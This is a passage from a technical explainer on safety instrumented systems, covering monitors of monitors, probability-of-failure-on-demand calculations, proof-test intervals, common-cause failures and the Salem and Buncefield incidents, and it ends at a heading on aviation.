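The relay could also fail by opening on its own during a bend, which would take away the steering assistance. A safety mechanism can therefore cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. Grosse and colleagues separate these two kinds of failure by dividing a mechanism's logic into an *active* part, whose faults can cause harm directly, and a *passive* part, whose faults matter only in combination with another fault.

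The error-correcting code on the memory, for example, uses both active and passive logic. An encoder adds check bits to data before they enter the memory, and a decoder uses these bits to repair and report errors when the data come out. The repair logic is active because all the data pass through it and a fault there can corrupt correct data. The logic that only sets a warning flag is passive. In the smaller memory, the decoder had 986 possible faults in its active part and 54 in its passive part.

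Grosse and colleagues traced faults through the circuit and found that only about half of those in the active decoder could cause harm, whereas a cautious analyst would first assume that all of them could. The mechanism itself caught more than a third of the harmful ones. Detection also depends on which warnings the rest of the system reads. With a similar decoder in a microcontroller, the system detected 40% of the relevant faults in the passive part when it read only the flag for double errors, and 89.5% when it also read the flag for single errors.

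The distinction also affects the choice between an alarm and a forced stop. A false trip on the heated vessel ruins only a batch, but wrongly cutting engine power while a car is overtaking is itself dangerous. The E-Gas guidelines therefore call for staged reactions and allow an engine stop only when no other reaction would keep the car controllable.

### Who monitors the monitor?

A sceptic can object that this arrangement never ends. Level 2 may fail, so it needs level 3, but the chip in level 3 may also fail and would seem to need level 4, and so on.

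Engineers reply that each added level matters less. A broken chip contributes to an accident only if level 2 then develops a fault that the chip would have caught, and level 1 makes an error while both remain unrepaired. Suppose that each of these three failures has a chance of one in 100,000 during a given trip, that they are independent, and that a test before each trip finds any left over. The chance of all three on the same trip is then at most one in 10<sup>15</sup>, so a fourth level would reduce an already negligible risk.

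Each successive level is also simpler. Level 1 contains all the software that runs the engine, level 2 contains a few tables and a comparison, and the chip contains little more than a list of questions and answers. The E-Gas guidelines call for this simplicity and suggest building the chip's functions in fixed circuitry. A device with two questions and two answers is simple enough to test completely, so it can be tested periodically instead of adding another monitor. For example, the processor can send a wrong answer on purpose and check that the chip's error counter rises.

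Two monitors can also check each other. In the design by Fu and colleagues for automated driving, one monitor runs on the main driving computer and another on a separate safety controller, and they check each other by exchanging questions and answers. Fu and colleagues describe a case with three faults. A sensor fails, and the program watching it fails before reporting the fault. The monitor on the main computer detects that the program has failed and shuts down the affected driving software, and the safety controller begins to pull the car over. Then the safety controller fails too. The main computer's monitor detects this and brakes the car to a halt without using any sensors.

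ISO 26262 is largely consistent with the engineers' reply, and normally lets analysts disregard combinations of three or more independent faults. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) quotes an exception from the standard, which requires analysts to consider such combinations when the safety concept relies on redundant safety mechanisms. Designs for automated driving often rely on such mechanisms.

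The reply depends on repair, because a chip that nobody ever tests may add almost nothing after enough years. It also depends on independence, which a shared power supply or clock can undermine. A Texas Instruments safety manual (2023), which recommends E-Gas as a model for other machines too, warns designers to deal with such common failures. The 2016 steering paper adds that analysts tend to assume that events are independent when they have drawn them as separate boxes.

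Adding levels does not protect against a mistake in the requirements, because level 3 can show only that level 2 still computes what its designers specified. If an engineer enters too high a permissible torque in level 2's table, the stored answers in the chip will normally come from the same table, and the processor will pass every test despite the wrong limit.

The argument from simplicity is also weaker for automated driving. Without a driver there is no pedal position to compare with the car's behaviour, so level 2 needs another way to judge whether a manoeuvre is acceptable. Fu and colleagues use a second driving channel with its own sensors and simpler algorithms, which is still far more complicated than a torque table. The system also cannot cut the power and leave the rest to the driver. *Autonomous vehicles can rely on these chassis functions*, an account by the engineering company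 IAV of work on a driverless shuttle in Hamburg, describes an adapted form of the three levels combined with backup components that keep the steering working after a fault. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) warns that many of the standard's detailed analyses become very burdensome or even impossible because the hardware in automated vehicles is so much more powerful than in older control systems.

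Complex monitors can fail even when every part works as designed. Fu and colleagues built a mathematical model of their system and had a computer search all its possible states, which numbered more than a billion in the final version. After more than ten days, the search of an early version found a deadlock, a state in which nothing further could happen. The safety controller had filled the network with messages about a faulty sensor. The main computer's monitor then detected a fault in the safety controller and tried to send the car to a repair shop, but its command could not get through. The deadlock appeared only when the model's network could hold three waiting messages, and the same design had passed every check with room for one or two.

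Fu and colleagues corrected the fault and proved that the final model met all five of their safety requirements. The proof assumes that the system detects every fault and that only certain combinations of faults occur. It therefore shows that the monitors respond correctly to detected faults but does not cover hidden failures.

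## Calculating the effect of monitors and test intervals

Monitors and proof tests both limit how long a hidden failure can last. Engineers calculate the benefit from how often such failures occur and how long each one stays hidden. The high-pressure trip on the heated vessel is a convenient example because it has only one sensor, one logic unit and one contactor. The failure rates used here are illustrative.

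### The trip on its own

Suppose the trip develops hidden failures at a constant rate *λ*. The chance that it has failed by a time *t* after a successful test is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup> ≈ *λt*

The approximation works while *λt* is well below 1. After the test interval *T*, technicians test the trip again and repair any failure, so the chance drops back to zero. Plotted over several years, it looks like the teeth of a saw, each rising from 0 to *λT*. A demand may come at any moment, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average height of a tooth:

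PFD = (1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *λt* d*t* = *λT*/2

Let *λ* be 2×10<sup>-6</sup> per hour, or one hidden failure in about 57 years. With a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is 2×10<sup>-6</sup> × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088. The exact integral gives 0.0087. The trip would fail on roughly one demand in 114.

The same figure is the average share of time for which the trip is out of action, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. Here that is an average of 77 hours a year. In most years the trip works throughout, but in a year when it fails, it is out of action for about six months on average. By Lundteigen and Rausand's calculation, the owner of one such trip should expect about 56 clean yearly tests before one finds a failure. A clean record at a single plant is therefore weak evidence that *λ* is as low as the supplier promised. With 25 identical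 trips, yearly tests should find a failure about every second year.

The formula assumes that the failure rate does not rise with age, and that every test finds every hidden failure, takes no time and does no damage. It also assumes that demands are rare and unrelated to the test schedule. Most of these assumptions need correcting in practice, some by a large amount.

For small probabilities, the PFD of the whole trip is the sum of the PFDs of its parts. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) uses rates of 1×10<sup>-6</sup> per hour for a pressure sensor, 1×10<sup>-7</sup> for a logic unit and 3×10<sup>-6</sup> for an emergency valve. It describes these as hypothetical but not far from handbook values. The valve accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total.

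IEC 61508 sorts protective layers into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each ten times as demanding as the one below:

| Level | PFD, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> |
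| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> |

The trip's PFD of 0.0088 falls within SIL 2, but a failure rate 15% higher would put it in SIL 1. Few failure rates are known that precisely. The steering paper in In Compliance warns that available data on electronic parts vary widely, so any PFD calculated from them is also uncertain.

Under IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, a layer must tolerate a minimum number of faults, as well as have a low enough PFD, to reach a given SIL. According to the white paper by Lundteigen and colleagues, a layer that a single fault can disable may reach SIL 2 if demands are rare, but SIL 3 always requires the layer to tolerate one fault.

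### Adding an integrity monitor

We now add an integrity monitor with a diagnostic coverage *c* of 0.9 to the trip. The monitor fails silently at a rate *λ*<sub>m</sub> of 5×10<sup>-6</sup> per hour, or about once in 23 years. Technicians test both the trip and the monitor yearly. We assume for now that when a working monitor detects a fault, someone repairs the fault at once or the vessel stops until they do.

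One failure in ten is of a kind that the monitor cannot detect. These failures wait for the proof test as before, and contribute

(1 − *c*)*λT*/2 = 0.1 × 0.00876 ≈ 0.00088

The other nine in ten stay hidden only if the monitor is already dead when they occur. At a time *s* after the tests, the chance of a dead monitor is about *λ*<sub>m</sub>*s*. The chance that a covered failure occurs during a short time d*s* while the monitor is dead is therefore *cλ* × *λ*<sub>m</sub>*s* d*s*. Adding this up from 0 to *t* gives *cλλ*<sub>m</sub>*t*²/2, and the average over the test interval is

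(1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> (*cλλ*<sub>m</sub>*t*²/2) d*t* = *cλλ*<sub>m</sub>*T*²/6 ≈ 0.00012

Lundteigen and Rausand derive a similar expression, *λ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub>*T*²/3, for two redundant devices that do the same job. The denominator is 3 instead of 6 because either device may fail first. With a trip and its monitor, harm results only if the monitor fails first, because a working monitor would report the trip's failure.

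The total is 0.00099, about a ninth of the PFD without a monitor. Nearly nine-tenths of what remains comes from failures that the monitor cannot detect, so a more reliable monitor would help little. A monitor that never failed would reduce the total only to 0.00088, while raising the coverage from 0.9 to 0.95 would reduce it to 0.00056. The steering example in In Compliance has the same structure one level down. There, faults outside the safety mechanism's coverage make up an even larger share, 99.98% of the calculated probability for the motor's driver, and double faults make up the rest.

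On paper, 0.00099 just qualifies for SIL 3. The vessel still can't claim it, because one welded contactor disables the protection.

The assumption of instant repair matters if the monitor only raises an alarm and the vessel keeps running. The trip is then out of action for the repair time *R* after each detected failure, which adds *cλR* to the PFD. A repair within 8 hours adds a negligible 0.000014. If the spare part takes a month to arrive, the wait adds 0.0013, more than all other contributions combined. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a safety valve in a subsea oil well, where a repair requires a special rig and takes a month. With 8×10<sup>-6</sup> failures an hour, the wait for repairs alone adds 0.0058.

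Suppose next that technicians test the trip every year but never test the monitor. After a time *t*, the monitor is dead with probability 1 − e<sup>−*λ*<sub>m</sub>*t*</sup>, and a dead monitor covers nothing. Over the following year the PFD is about

[(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − e<sup>−*λ*<sub>m</sub>*t*</sup>)] × *λT*/2

After 5 years the chance of a dead monitor is 20% and the PFD is 0.0024. After 10 years the figures are 35% and 0.0037, and after 20 years they are 58% and about 0.0055. By then the monitor has lost more than half its benefit, with no sign of this on the control panel. The calculation is slightly pessimistic, because technicians who find a broken trip at the yearly test should ask why no alarm sounded and discover the dead monitor. But the chance of this happening in 20 years is only about one in ten.

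If the trip and the monitor are each tested yearly, testing them six months apart helps a little. A newly repaired monitor can then report a covered failure already present in the trip, provided it checks the trip's condition continuously. This lowers the double-failure term by three-eighths, from 0.00012 to 0.00007. Golay (2005) obtains the same ratio for two redundant units in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a set of lecture slides on nuclear reliability.

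### Failures that disable both devices

The double-failure term assumes the two failures are independent, but a power surge might burn out the trip's logic unit and the monitor together. Engineers usually model such *common-cause failures* with a single fraction, *β*, the share of failures that disable both devices.

If *β* is 5% of the covered failures, these stay hidden until the next test however reliable the monitor normally is. They add

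*βcλT*/2 = 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.00876 ≈ 0.0004

This is more than three times the contribution from independent double failures. The total rises to about 0.0014, so the trip no longer meets even the numerical limit for SIL 3.

Common-cause failures contribute more than independent failures once *β* exceeds *λ*<sub>m</sub>*T*/3, the value at which the two terms are equal. This threshold is 1.5% for this vessel and falls to 0.12% with monthly tests. Testing more often reduces coincident independent failures more than common-cause failures, because the independent term is proportional to *T*² and the common-cause term to *T*.

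The pattern is similar for redundant sensors. Lundteigen and Rausand consider three sensors, any two of which can trigger the protection. Each has 10<sup>-6</sup> hidden failures an hour and is tested yearly. If 10% of failures are common to all three sensors, these shared failures account for about 87% of the PFD.

*β* is hard to estimate because a plant that sees one hidden failure in several decades will hardly ever see a double one, so its engineers have to borrow the value. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives factors for various kinds of equipment, based on operating experience. For the other inputs, SINTEF's *New handbook reliability data for safety equipment* describes a collection of failure rates, diagnostic coverages and proof-test coverages drawn from field reports. Engineers who borrow *β* are assuming that their plant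 separates its devices about as well as the plants in the data did.

### Tests that miss failures

Proof tests also miss some failures. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) therefore divides dangerous failures into those that automatic checks reveal, those that only a proof test or a real demand reveals, and those that only a real demand reveals.

The same split into covered and uncovered failures works here. Let *E* be the share of hidden failures that the proof test finds. In the model of *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010), the chance that a device still works is

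e<sup>−*Eλ*(*t* − *t*<sub>last</sub>)</sup> × e<sup>−(1 − *E*)*λt*</sup>

where *t* is the device's age and *t*<sub>last</sub> its age at the last test. Each test restarts the clock for the failures it can find. The clock for the others runs from the day of installation until someone replaces the device or tests it more thoroughly.

If the trip has no monitor and the yearly test finds 90% of hidden failures, the failures it finds contribute 0.9 × 0.00876, or 0.0079, to the PFD. After 20 years, the chance that the trip has a failure the test can't find is 0.034, which brings the PFD to about 0.042. The PFD passes 0.01 during the second year, so a trip that seemed to be SIL 2 is actually SIL 1 for nearly its whole life.

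Adding the monitor helps only if it detects failures that the test misses. If their blind spots are unrelated, about 1% of failures escape both, and after 20 years these contribute 0.0035. If both miss the same 10%, the contribution is 0.034, as if there were no monitor. Such overlap is quite plausible. Welded contacts, for example, escape both the monitor and any proof test that stops at the logic unit's output. A test designed to find the failures the monitor misses is far more useful than one that repeats the monitor's checks.

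HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* considers a shut-off valve that can be closed fully only once every four years, when the whole plant is down. The valve's illustrative failure rates add up to 0.016 a year, which gives a PFD of 0.032. Operators can also move the valve part of the way every three months without stopping production. This partial test finds a stuck valve or a blocked solenoid, faults that together occur 0.009 times a year, but it can't show whether the valve would close tightly. Adding the partial test lowers the PFD to 0.015. Even if the operators moved the valve every hour, the PFD would still be 0.014, because only the full test every four years can find the remaining faults.

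Some calculations instead treat the failures that tests miss as a fixed amount. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes how the Norwegian PDS method adds a constant probability of "test-independent failure" to the PFD and to the known downtime. Lundteigen (2007) notes that these failures are often systematic, meaning that they come from a mistake rather than wear. A constant suits a mistake such as installing the vessel's sensor where it can't measure the true pressure, which is equally harmful in the first year and the twentieth. But corrosion in a part that nobody tests gets more likely with age, so a constant would understate it in an old plant.

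More frequent hardware tests do not reduce failures caused by software flaws, just as they do not help with the badly placed sensor. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* argues that the average PFD in IEC 61508 is primarily a measure for hardware, with its repairs and proof tests, and models on-demand software with a constant chance of failure at each demand. If a flaw in a programmable layer defeats it in one demand out of 500, the flaw adds 0.002 to the layer's probability of failure on demand until someone corrects the program, whether technicians test the hardware yearly or daily.

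### How often to test

Since the basic PFD is *λT*/2, testing more often always seems better. But many tests put the layer out of action while they run. If the vessel keeps running during a test that takes *τ* hours, the trip is unavailable for a further share *τ*/*T* of the time, and the total is

*U*(*T*) = *λT*/2 + *τ*/*T*

The slope of this curve is *λ*/2 − *τ*/*T*², which is zero when

*T* = √(2*τ*/*λ*)

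For the trip with no monitor and a test that takes four hours, the best test interval is √(8 / 2×10<sup>-6</sup>), or 2,000 hours, about 12 weeks. Hidden failures and testing then contribute 0.002 each, for a total of 0.004. The total is 0.0092 with yearly tests and 0.0062 with monthly tests. Weekly tests are far worse than yearly ones, at 0.024, because the trip is disconnected for four hours of every 168.

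The curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total by only 25%, from 0.004 to 0.005, so uncertainty in *λ* matters little when choosing the interval. If the vessel is stopped during the test, the *τ*/*T* term disappears, and wear and lost production limit how often the test is run instead.

Golay derives the same formula with the average repair time per test added to *τ*. In one example, the equipment fails at 10<sup>-4</sup> per hour, a test takes 25 hours, and one test in a hundred leads to a 60-hour repair. The best interval is then 716 hours, or about a month.

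A monitor lengthens the best interval, because the test then has fewer failures left to find. Replacing *λ* with (1 − *c*)*λ* gives 6,300 hours for the monitored trip, nearly nine months. The total at that interval is 0.0013, and yearly tests give almost exactly the same. (Both figures leave out common causes and double failures, which would shorten the interval somewhat.)

The simple formula would lengthen the test interval tenfold for a monitor that detects 99% of failures. McWilliams and Martz (1981) found a factor of only about four for such a monitor in *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*. They modelled standby equipment of the kind used in nuclear plants, and included a failure rate that rises with age and several kinds of human error. The simple formula is a reasonable starting point, but its answer should not be used to justify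 very long intervals.

One of those human errors limits what any schedule can achieve. To test the trip, a technician closes a small valve between the vessel and the sensor, and may forget to open it again. Let *h* be the chance that a test leaves the trip disabled in this way, and suppose that the next test always reveals the mistake. A fraction *h* of all intervals then passes without protection, so the total becomes

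*U*(*T*) = *h* + *λT*/2 + *τ*/*T*

(This omits a small correction for intervals in which the trip is disabled and would also have failed.) The term *h* does not depend on *T*. With *h* at 1%, the nominal value that McWilliams and Martz used for each kind of error, yearly testing disables the trip for one year in a hundred. Testing every 2,000 hours disables it more than four times as often, but for only 12 weeks each time, so the trip is still disabled 1% of the time. Moving from yearly tests to the supposed best interval then lowers the total only from 0.019 to 0.014, and the trip stays in SIL 1.

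Because *h* has no effect on the slope, it does not change the best interval in this formula or in Golay's. In the model by McWilliams and Martz, the best interval depended on *h*, probably because their equipment ages and a repair makes it new again. Of the four errors they studied, only returning the equipment to service in a bad state significantly reduced the achievable availability when the test interval was optimal. Catching this error requires a separate check after each test or a monitor that can detect a disabled trip. If a monitor promptly caught nine in ten of these mistakes, their contribution would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, a reduction that changing the test schedule cannot achieve.

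### When demands are frequent

The PFD is the chance of failure per demand, so the number of accidents also depends on how often demands occur. The usual estimate of the accident rate is the demand rate *δ* multiplied by the PFD, or *δλT*/2. This estimate assumes that a test nearly always finds a hidden failure before a demand occurs, which is not true when demands are frequent.

Suppose the trip fails with a time *x* left until the next test. If demands arrive at random at the rate *δ*, the chance that at least one comes before the test is 1 − e<sup>−*δx*</sup>. The first one bursts the vessel, and the owner then installs a working trip along with a new vessel. A failure is about equally likely at any point in the interval, so *x* can be anything from 0 to *T*, and the average chance that a failure ends in an accident is

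(1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> (1 − e<sup>−*δx*</sup>) d*x* = 1 − (1 − e<sup>−*δT*</sup>)/(*δT*)

Multiplying by the rate of hidden failures gives the accident rate:

*λ*[1 − (1 − e<sup>−*δT*</sup>)/(*δT*)]

For the trip without a monitor and with yearly tests, the results are:

| Demands per year | Hidden failures that a demand finds first | Accidents per year | Usual estimate, *δλT*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
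| 0.1 | 5% | 0.00085 (one in 1,180 years) | 0.00088 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.0064 (one in 155 years) | 0.0088 |
| 2 | 57% | 0.0099 (one in 100 years) | 0.0175 |
| 52 | 98% | 0.0172 (one in 58 years) | 0.46 |

The usual estimate is only 3% too high at 0.1 demands a year, but 76% too high at 2 demands a year. At one demand a week, it gives a burst about every two years, even though the trip fails only once in 57 years. The true accident rate can never exceed *λ*, because each hidden failure causes at most one accident.

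Retraining a controller could raise the demands on the trip from 0.1 to 2 a year, which would make accidents about 12 times as frequent even though the trip itself had not changed. The chance of failure per demand would fall from 0.0085 to 0.0050, because accidents cut short some of the time that the trip would have spent broken. A manager who looked only at that figure would think the trip had improved.

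Above one demand a year, IEC 61508 rates a layer by its dangerous failures per hour instead of its PFD. For a single device, this rate is *λ*. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) favors the hourly measure for frequent demands because relying on the PFD can lead to over-engineering. The vessel's trip, with 2×10<sup>-6</sup> failures per hour, is SIL 1 by the hourly measure but SIL 2 by its PFD. Lundteigen and colleagues report that IEC 61511 permits either measure for frequent demands without explaining how to choose, so the level that a plant claims may depend on which measure its engineers choose.

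The dividing line of one demand a year is also hard to justify. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) calls the distinction somewhat arbitrary and recommends a general expression that covers both low and high demand. In the formula above, the accident rate depends on *δ* only through the product *δT*, the expected number of demands between tests. A layer with one demand a year and a test every four years counts as "low demand", yet the usual estimate of its accident rate is more than two and a half times the correct value. The rule of thumb in HSE's valve example, that *δT* should be far below 1, is a better criterion because it takes account of the test interval as well as the demand rate.

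When *δT* is large, more testing achieves little until the tests outnumber the demands. At 2 demands a year, replacing yearly tests with quarterly ones cuts the accident rate from 0.0099 to 0.0037 a year. At one demand a week, the same change only cuts it from 0.0172 to 0.0162. In a white paper, Lundteigen and colleagues used the usual estimate to calculate how often a flare system, which burns off gas released from a plant, would need testing. They allowed one accident in 10,000 years and assumed a mechanical backup behind the monitored valve. The valve and its sensor needed 3.6 tests a year with 2 demands a year, and 36 with 20 demands. With 20 demands and a limit ten times stricter, they needed 359, almost one a day. Lundteigen and colleagues judged such schedules unrealistic and expected wear from the tests to make the equipment less reliable.

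An integrity monitor works much better here because it can report a failure within seconds, before the next demand arrives, even when demands are weekly. Hidden failures of the monitored trip, including the common-cause and double failures calculated earlier, occur at about a sixth of the original rate. With one demand a week and yearly tests, the accident rate falls from one in 58 years to about one in 350 years.

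Demands can reveal hidden failures as tests do, but this helps only in a redundant layer. With a single trip, a demand that occurs during a hidden failure bursts the vessel. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a layer with two identical channels, either of which could act alone. If one channel has failed when a demand occurs, the other responds, and operators can repair the failed one before both fail. With long test intervals, the accident rate first rose with the demand rate and then fell over part of the range. The usual PFD formula greatly overestimated the accident rate as demands grew more frequent, while the formula for frequent demands underestimated it in the middle range. For a single trip, both formulas err on the safe side.

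If the heater goes off during a demand, the operators know that at least one channel worked, but not whether both did. Eisinger and colleagues therefore count a demand as a test only if the operators record it, check each component afterwards and write down the results.

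## How scheduled tests are done and how they fail

A technician carries out a proof test by hand, usually with part of the protection disabled. The failures it finds depend on where the technician applies the pressure and what they measure, and the trip may not work afterward if they don't put everything back carefully. The calculations so far simplify this by assuming that a test finds a certain share of hidden failures and leaves the layer in working order.

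### A full proof test

On the heated vessel, a full test between batches runs as follows:

1. **Bypass.** A technician closes the valve between the vessel and the trip's sensor pipe, and connects a hand pump and an accurate gauge just beyond it. The trip can no longer respond to the vessel.
2. **Simulated demand.** With the heater on low power, the technician slowly pumps up the pressure until it passes the limit.
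3. **Observed action.** A meter on the heater's supply shows whether the current stops. The technician writes down the pressure at which it stopped and how long the trip took.
4. **Restoration.** The technician releases the pressure, removes the pump, reopens the valve and resets the trip.
5. **Independent check.** A second person confirms that the valve is open and that, as the next batch warms up, the trip's reading rises together with the controller's.

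The pump's position matters because a test with the pump connected right beside the sensor would not reveal a plugged pipe. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, list unchecked sensor pipes and valves not checked for full closure among the common reasons why tests miss failures. They also want technicians to cut the signal and the power supply to confirm that the layer goes to its safe state.

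Technicians should not clean or adjust anything before the simulated demand. If they free a sticky contactor, they will record a pass for a trip that would have failed the day before. Green and Bell therefore ask technicians to record the result both "as found" and "as left", and to note whether the layer would have worked in a real demand. These records also provide the failure rates for the calculations. In one of their examples, 750 devices have 14 dangerous failures in ten years, a rate of about 2×10<sup>-7</sup> per hour. Repairs before the test would make that rate look lower than it is.

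An inaccurate test gauge can introduce faults. If it reads low, the technician may set every trip in the plant too high, including duplicates meant to back each other up. When a calibration shows that a test instrument is wrong, Green and Bell advise rechecking the equipment tested with it since its last good calibration.

The independent check is mainly meant to catch a forgotten bypass. According to the trade magazine Operations Engineer, bypasses include hand valves, devices that jam a valve in place, and key-operated overrides. A key switch can light a lamp in the control room, but a clamp on a valve usually can't, so someone has to inspect the valve in person.

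### Partial, automatic and staggered tests

A full test often requires a shutdown, so plants supplement it with cheaper ones that reveal fewer kinds of failure.

| Test | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof test | Plugged pipe, drifting sensor, dead logic unit, welded contacts | Faults that appear only in real operating conditions |
| Partial test, such as moving a shut-off valve part of the way | Stuck valve, blocked solenoid | A valve that leaks or stops just short of closing |
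| Automatic self-test | Processor and memory faults, broken wires | Plugged pipe and, usually, welded contacts |
| Staggered tests of duplicate channels | The same faults as the test used, but shared faults sooner | Whatever the test used misses |

Staggered tests can find shared faults sooner. Suppose the vessel has two identical trips, either of which can cut the heat, and technicians test each one at an interval *T*. If they test both on the same day, a fault that disables both, such as hardened grease, lasts *T*/2 on average. If they test the second trip midway between tests of the first, the shared fault lasts only *T*/4 on average, because the next test is never more than *T*/2 away. This halves the contribution of common-cause failures, provided that anyone who finds one trip broken checks the other at once. Staggering also reduces the chance that a technician who has misunderstood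 the procedure will disable both trips on the same afternoon.

Duplicate trips, like the shut-off paths of an electronic throttle, need separate tests, each with the other trip disabled. HSE lists redundant channels among the places where test methods fail to reveal faults, along with diagnostic functions, which include the integrity monitor.

### Testing the monitor

When a trip has no fault, testing it shows almost nothing about its monitor, because the alarm stays silent whether or not the monitor works. To test the monitor, technicians have to create a fault and see whether the alarm sounds.

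The first step of the proof test, closing the valve, cuts the trip's sensor off from the vessel, just as a plugged pipe would. If the technician traps some pressure in the pipe and leaves the valve closed while the vessel warms up, the two pressure readings should drift apart and set off the monitor's comparison alarm. Disconnecting the sensor wire tests the check for impossible signals, and halting the logic unit tests the check that it is still running. To test the check on the heater's current, the technician can hold the contactor closed while the logic unit commands it to open.

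Each of these faults tests only one of the monitor's functions, so the plant needs at least one fault for every kind of failure that its calculations assume the monitor will detect. The laboratories that certify self-testing sockets run similar tests, but only once for each design. A plant has to repeat them on each installed monitor because each can break separately.

The point where technicians inject a fault determines which parts of the monitor they test. Typing a false pressure into the monitor's software tests the comparison, but not the wiring that brings in the real reading. The test should also confirm that the alarm reaches the person who would have to act on it, since a warning lamp can light up where nobody sees it. Even a thorough set of injected faults doesn't measure diagnostic coverage, because the engineers chose faults that they expected the monitor to find. An injected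 fault can also be left in place by mistake after the test, so these tests need the same independent check.

### Salem: testing the wrong device

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, two circuit breakers in series fed the equipment that held the control rods above the reactor core. Opening either breaker would drop the rods and stop the reactor. Each breaker had two trip devices, either of which could open the breaker by pushing the same bar. The undervoltage device acted when it lost its supply voltage, and the shunt device acted when it received power. The automatic protection system was connected only to the undervoltage device, while the operators' manual switch triggered both.

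On 25 February 1983, the water in one of Unit 1's steam generators fell too low and the protection system signalled a trip, but both breakers stayed closed. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, which worked because the manual switch also operated the shunt devices.

The same failure had happened on a real demand three days earlier, but nobody had noticed. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), staff discovered it only on 26 February, when the regulator's questions led them to re-examine a computer printout.

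Plant staff had been tripping one of the two breakers each month through its undervoltage device, so each breaker had this test every two months. They also exercised the breakers every week through the shunt device, which showed that a breaker could open, but not that the automatic signal could open it.

At Unit 2, one breaker had already failed a test in August 1982, and another had failed to open during a real trip in January 1983. Technicians then cleaned and oiled the undervoltage devices on Unit 1 as well. Unit 1's breakers worked on 20 February and failed two days later. A worn device can work one day and fail soon after if the force it delivers is close to the force needed to move the trip bar. A passed test shows that the force was enough that day, but it doesn't measure the margin. The manufacturer expected the bar to need at most 31 ounces of force, but the NRC's consultants measured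 38 on one of Salem's breakers, and friction could reduce the force a device delivered.

The NRC thought several causes had combined, the most probable being wear from frequent use, made worse by poor lubrication. The plant had no maintenance procedure for these breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation.

Before restart, each new undervoltage device had to trip 25 times in a row at the manufacturer and ten more times on its breaker, at half-hour intervals. The gaps were presumably there because a mechanism that has just moved is less likely to stick. The NRC wanted a single failure to disqualify a device. Staff also had to measure the forces and report any device that delivered less than twice the force its bar needed.

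NRC's 1983 letter *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* extended the lessons to other plants by requiring reactors with this kind of breaker to connect the automatic signal to the shunt device too. The breaker could then open in a test even if one device was broken, so the letter's technical enclosure, which Foley, Dean and Hennick reproduce in *Closeout of IE Bulletin 85-02*, required plants to test each device separately.

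Cook Unit 2 had not yet made the change when one of its breakers failed to open in October 1985. Its undervoltage device was four months old and had operated only about 75 times, although the recommended replacement interval was 1,250 operations. The other breaker opened and shut down the reactor, but five days later it failed a test of its force. In response, the NRC required the remaining unmodified plants to test the device each month by hanging a 20-ounce weight on the trip bar. The device had to lift the weight three times in a row before staff lubricated any parts. If one breaker failed, staff had to test the other within eight hours.

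The later record was good. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) reviewed failures from 1986 to early 1991 and found only one case in which both devices failed to open a breaker. In several other cases, one device failed but the other worked. The NRC concluded that its measures had worked and dropped a further demand for life testing. Plants adopted better testing and the second automatic device in the same period, so the review can't show how much each one helped.

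### Buncefield: a test that disabled the switch

On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England was filling with petrol. At 3:05 the next morning its gauge stuck while the level kept rising, so none of the gauge's three alarms sounded. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves but did not. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, soon after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody.

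The official report, COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, explains how the switch worked. As the tank filled, its floating lid would lift a hanging weight, which raised a magnet and operated the switch. An external lever let technicians test the switch without overfilling the tank. The lever was horizontal in normal service, and raising it set off the alarm circuit. It could also drop below horizontal, a position for testing switches that detect a *low* level, but on a high-level switch this position disabled the protection.

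A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer did not explain this to the installer. The installer's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After each periodic test, the lever either stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it.

Repeating the test would not have revealed the fault. A technician who found the lever down and raised it would still hear the alarm and record a pass. The earlier formula for testing errors holds only if the next test always reveals the mistake, so it is too optimistic for a switch like this one. Recording the lever's position before the test would have exposed the problem, as would a second person who knew where the lever belonged. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which is better than either because it doesn't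 depend on anyone's attention.

The site also depended on the switch, probably more than its designers expected. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Whenever it stuck during filling, the switch was the only automatic protection left. Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm if the reading didn't change while fuel was flowing in, but the site had not upgraded.

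### Aviation's limit on hidden failures

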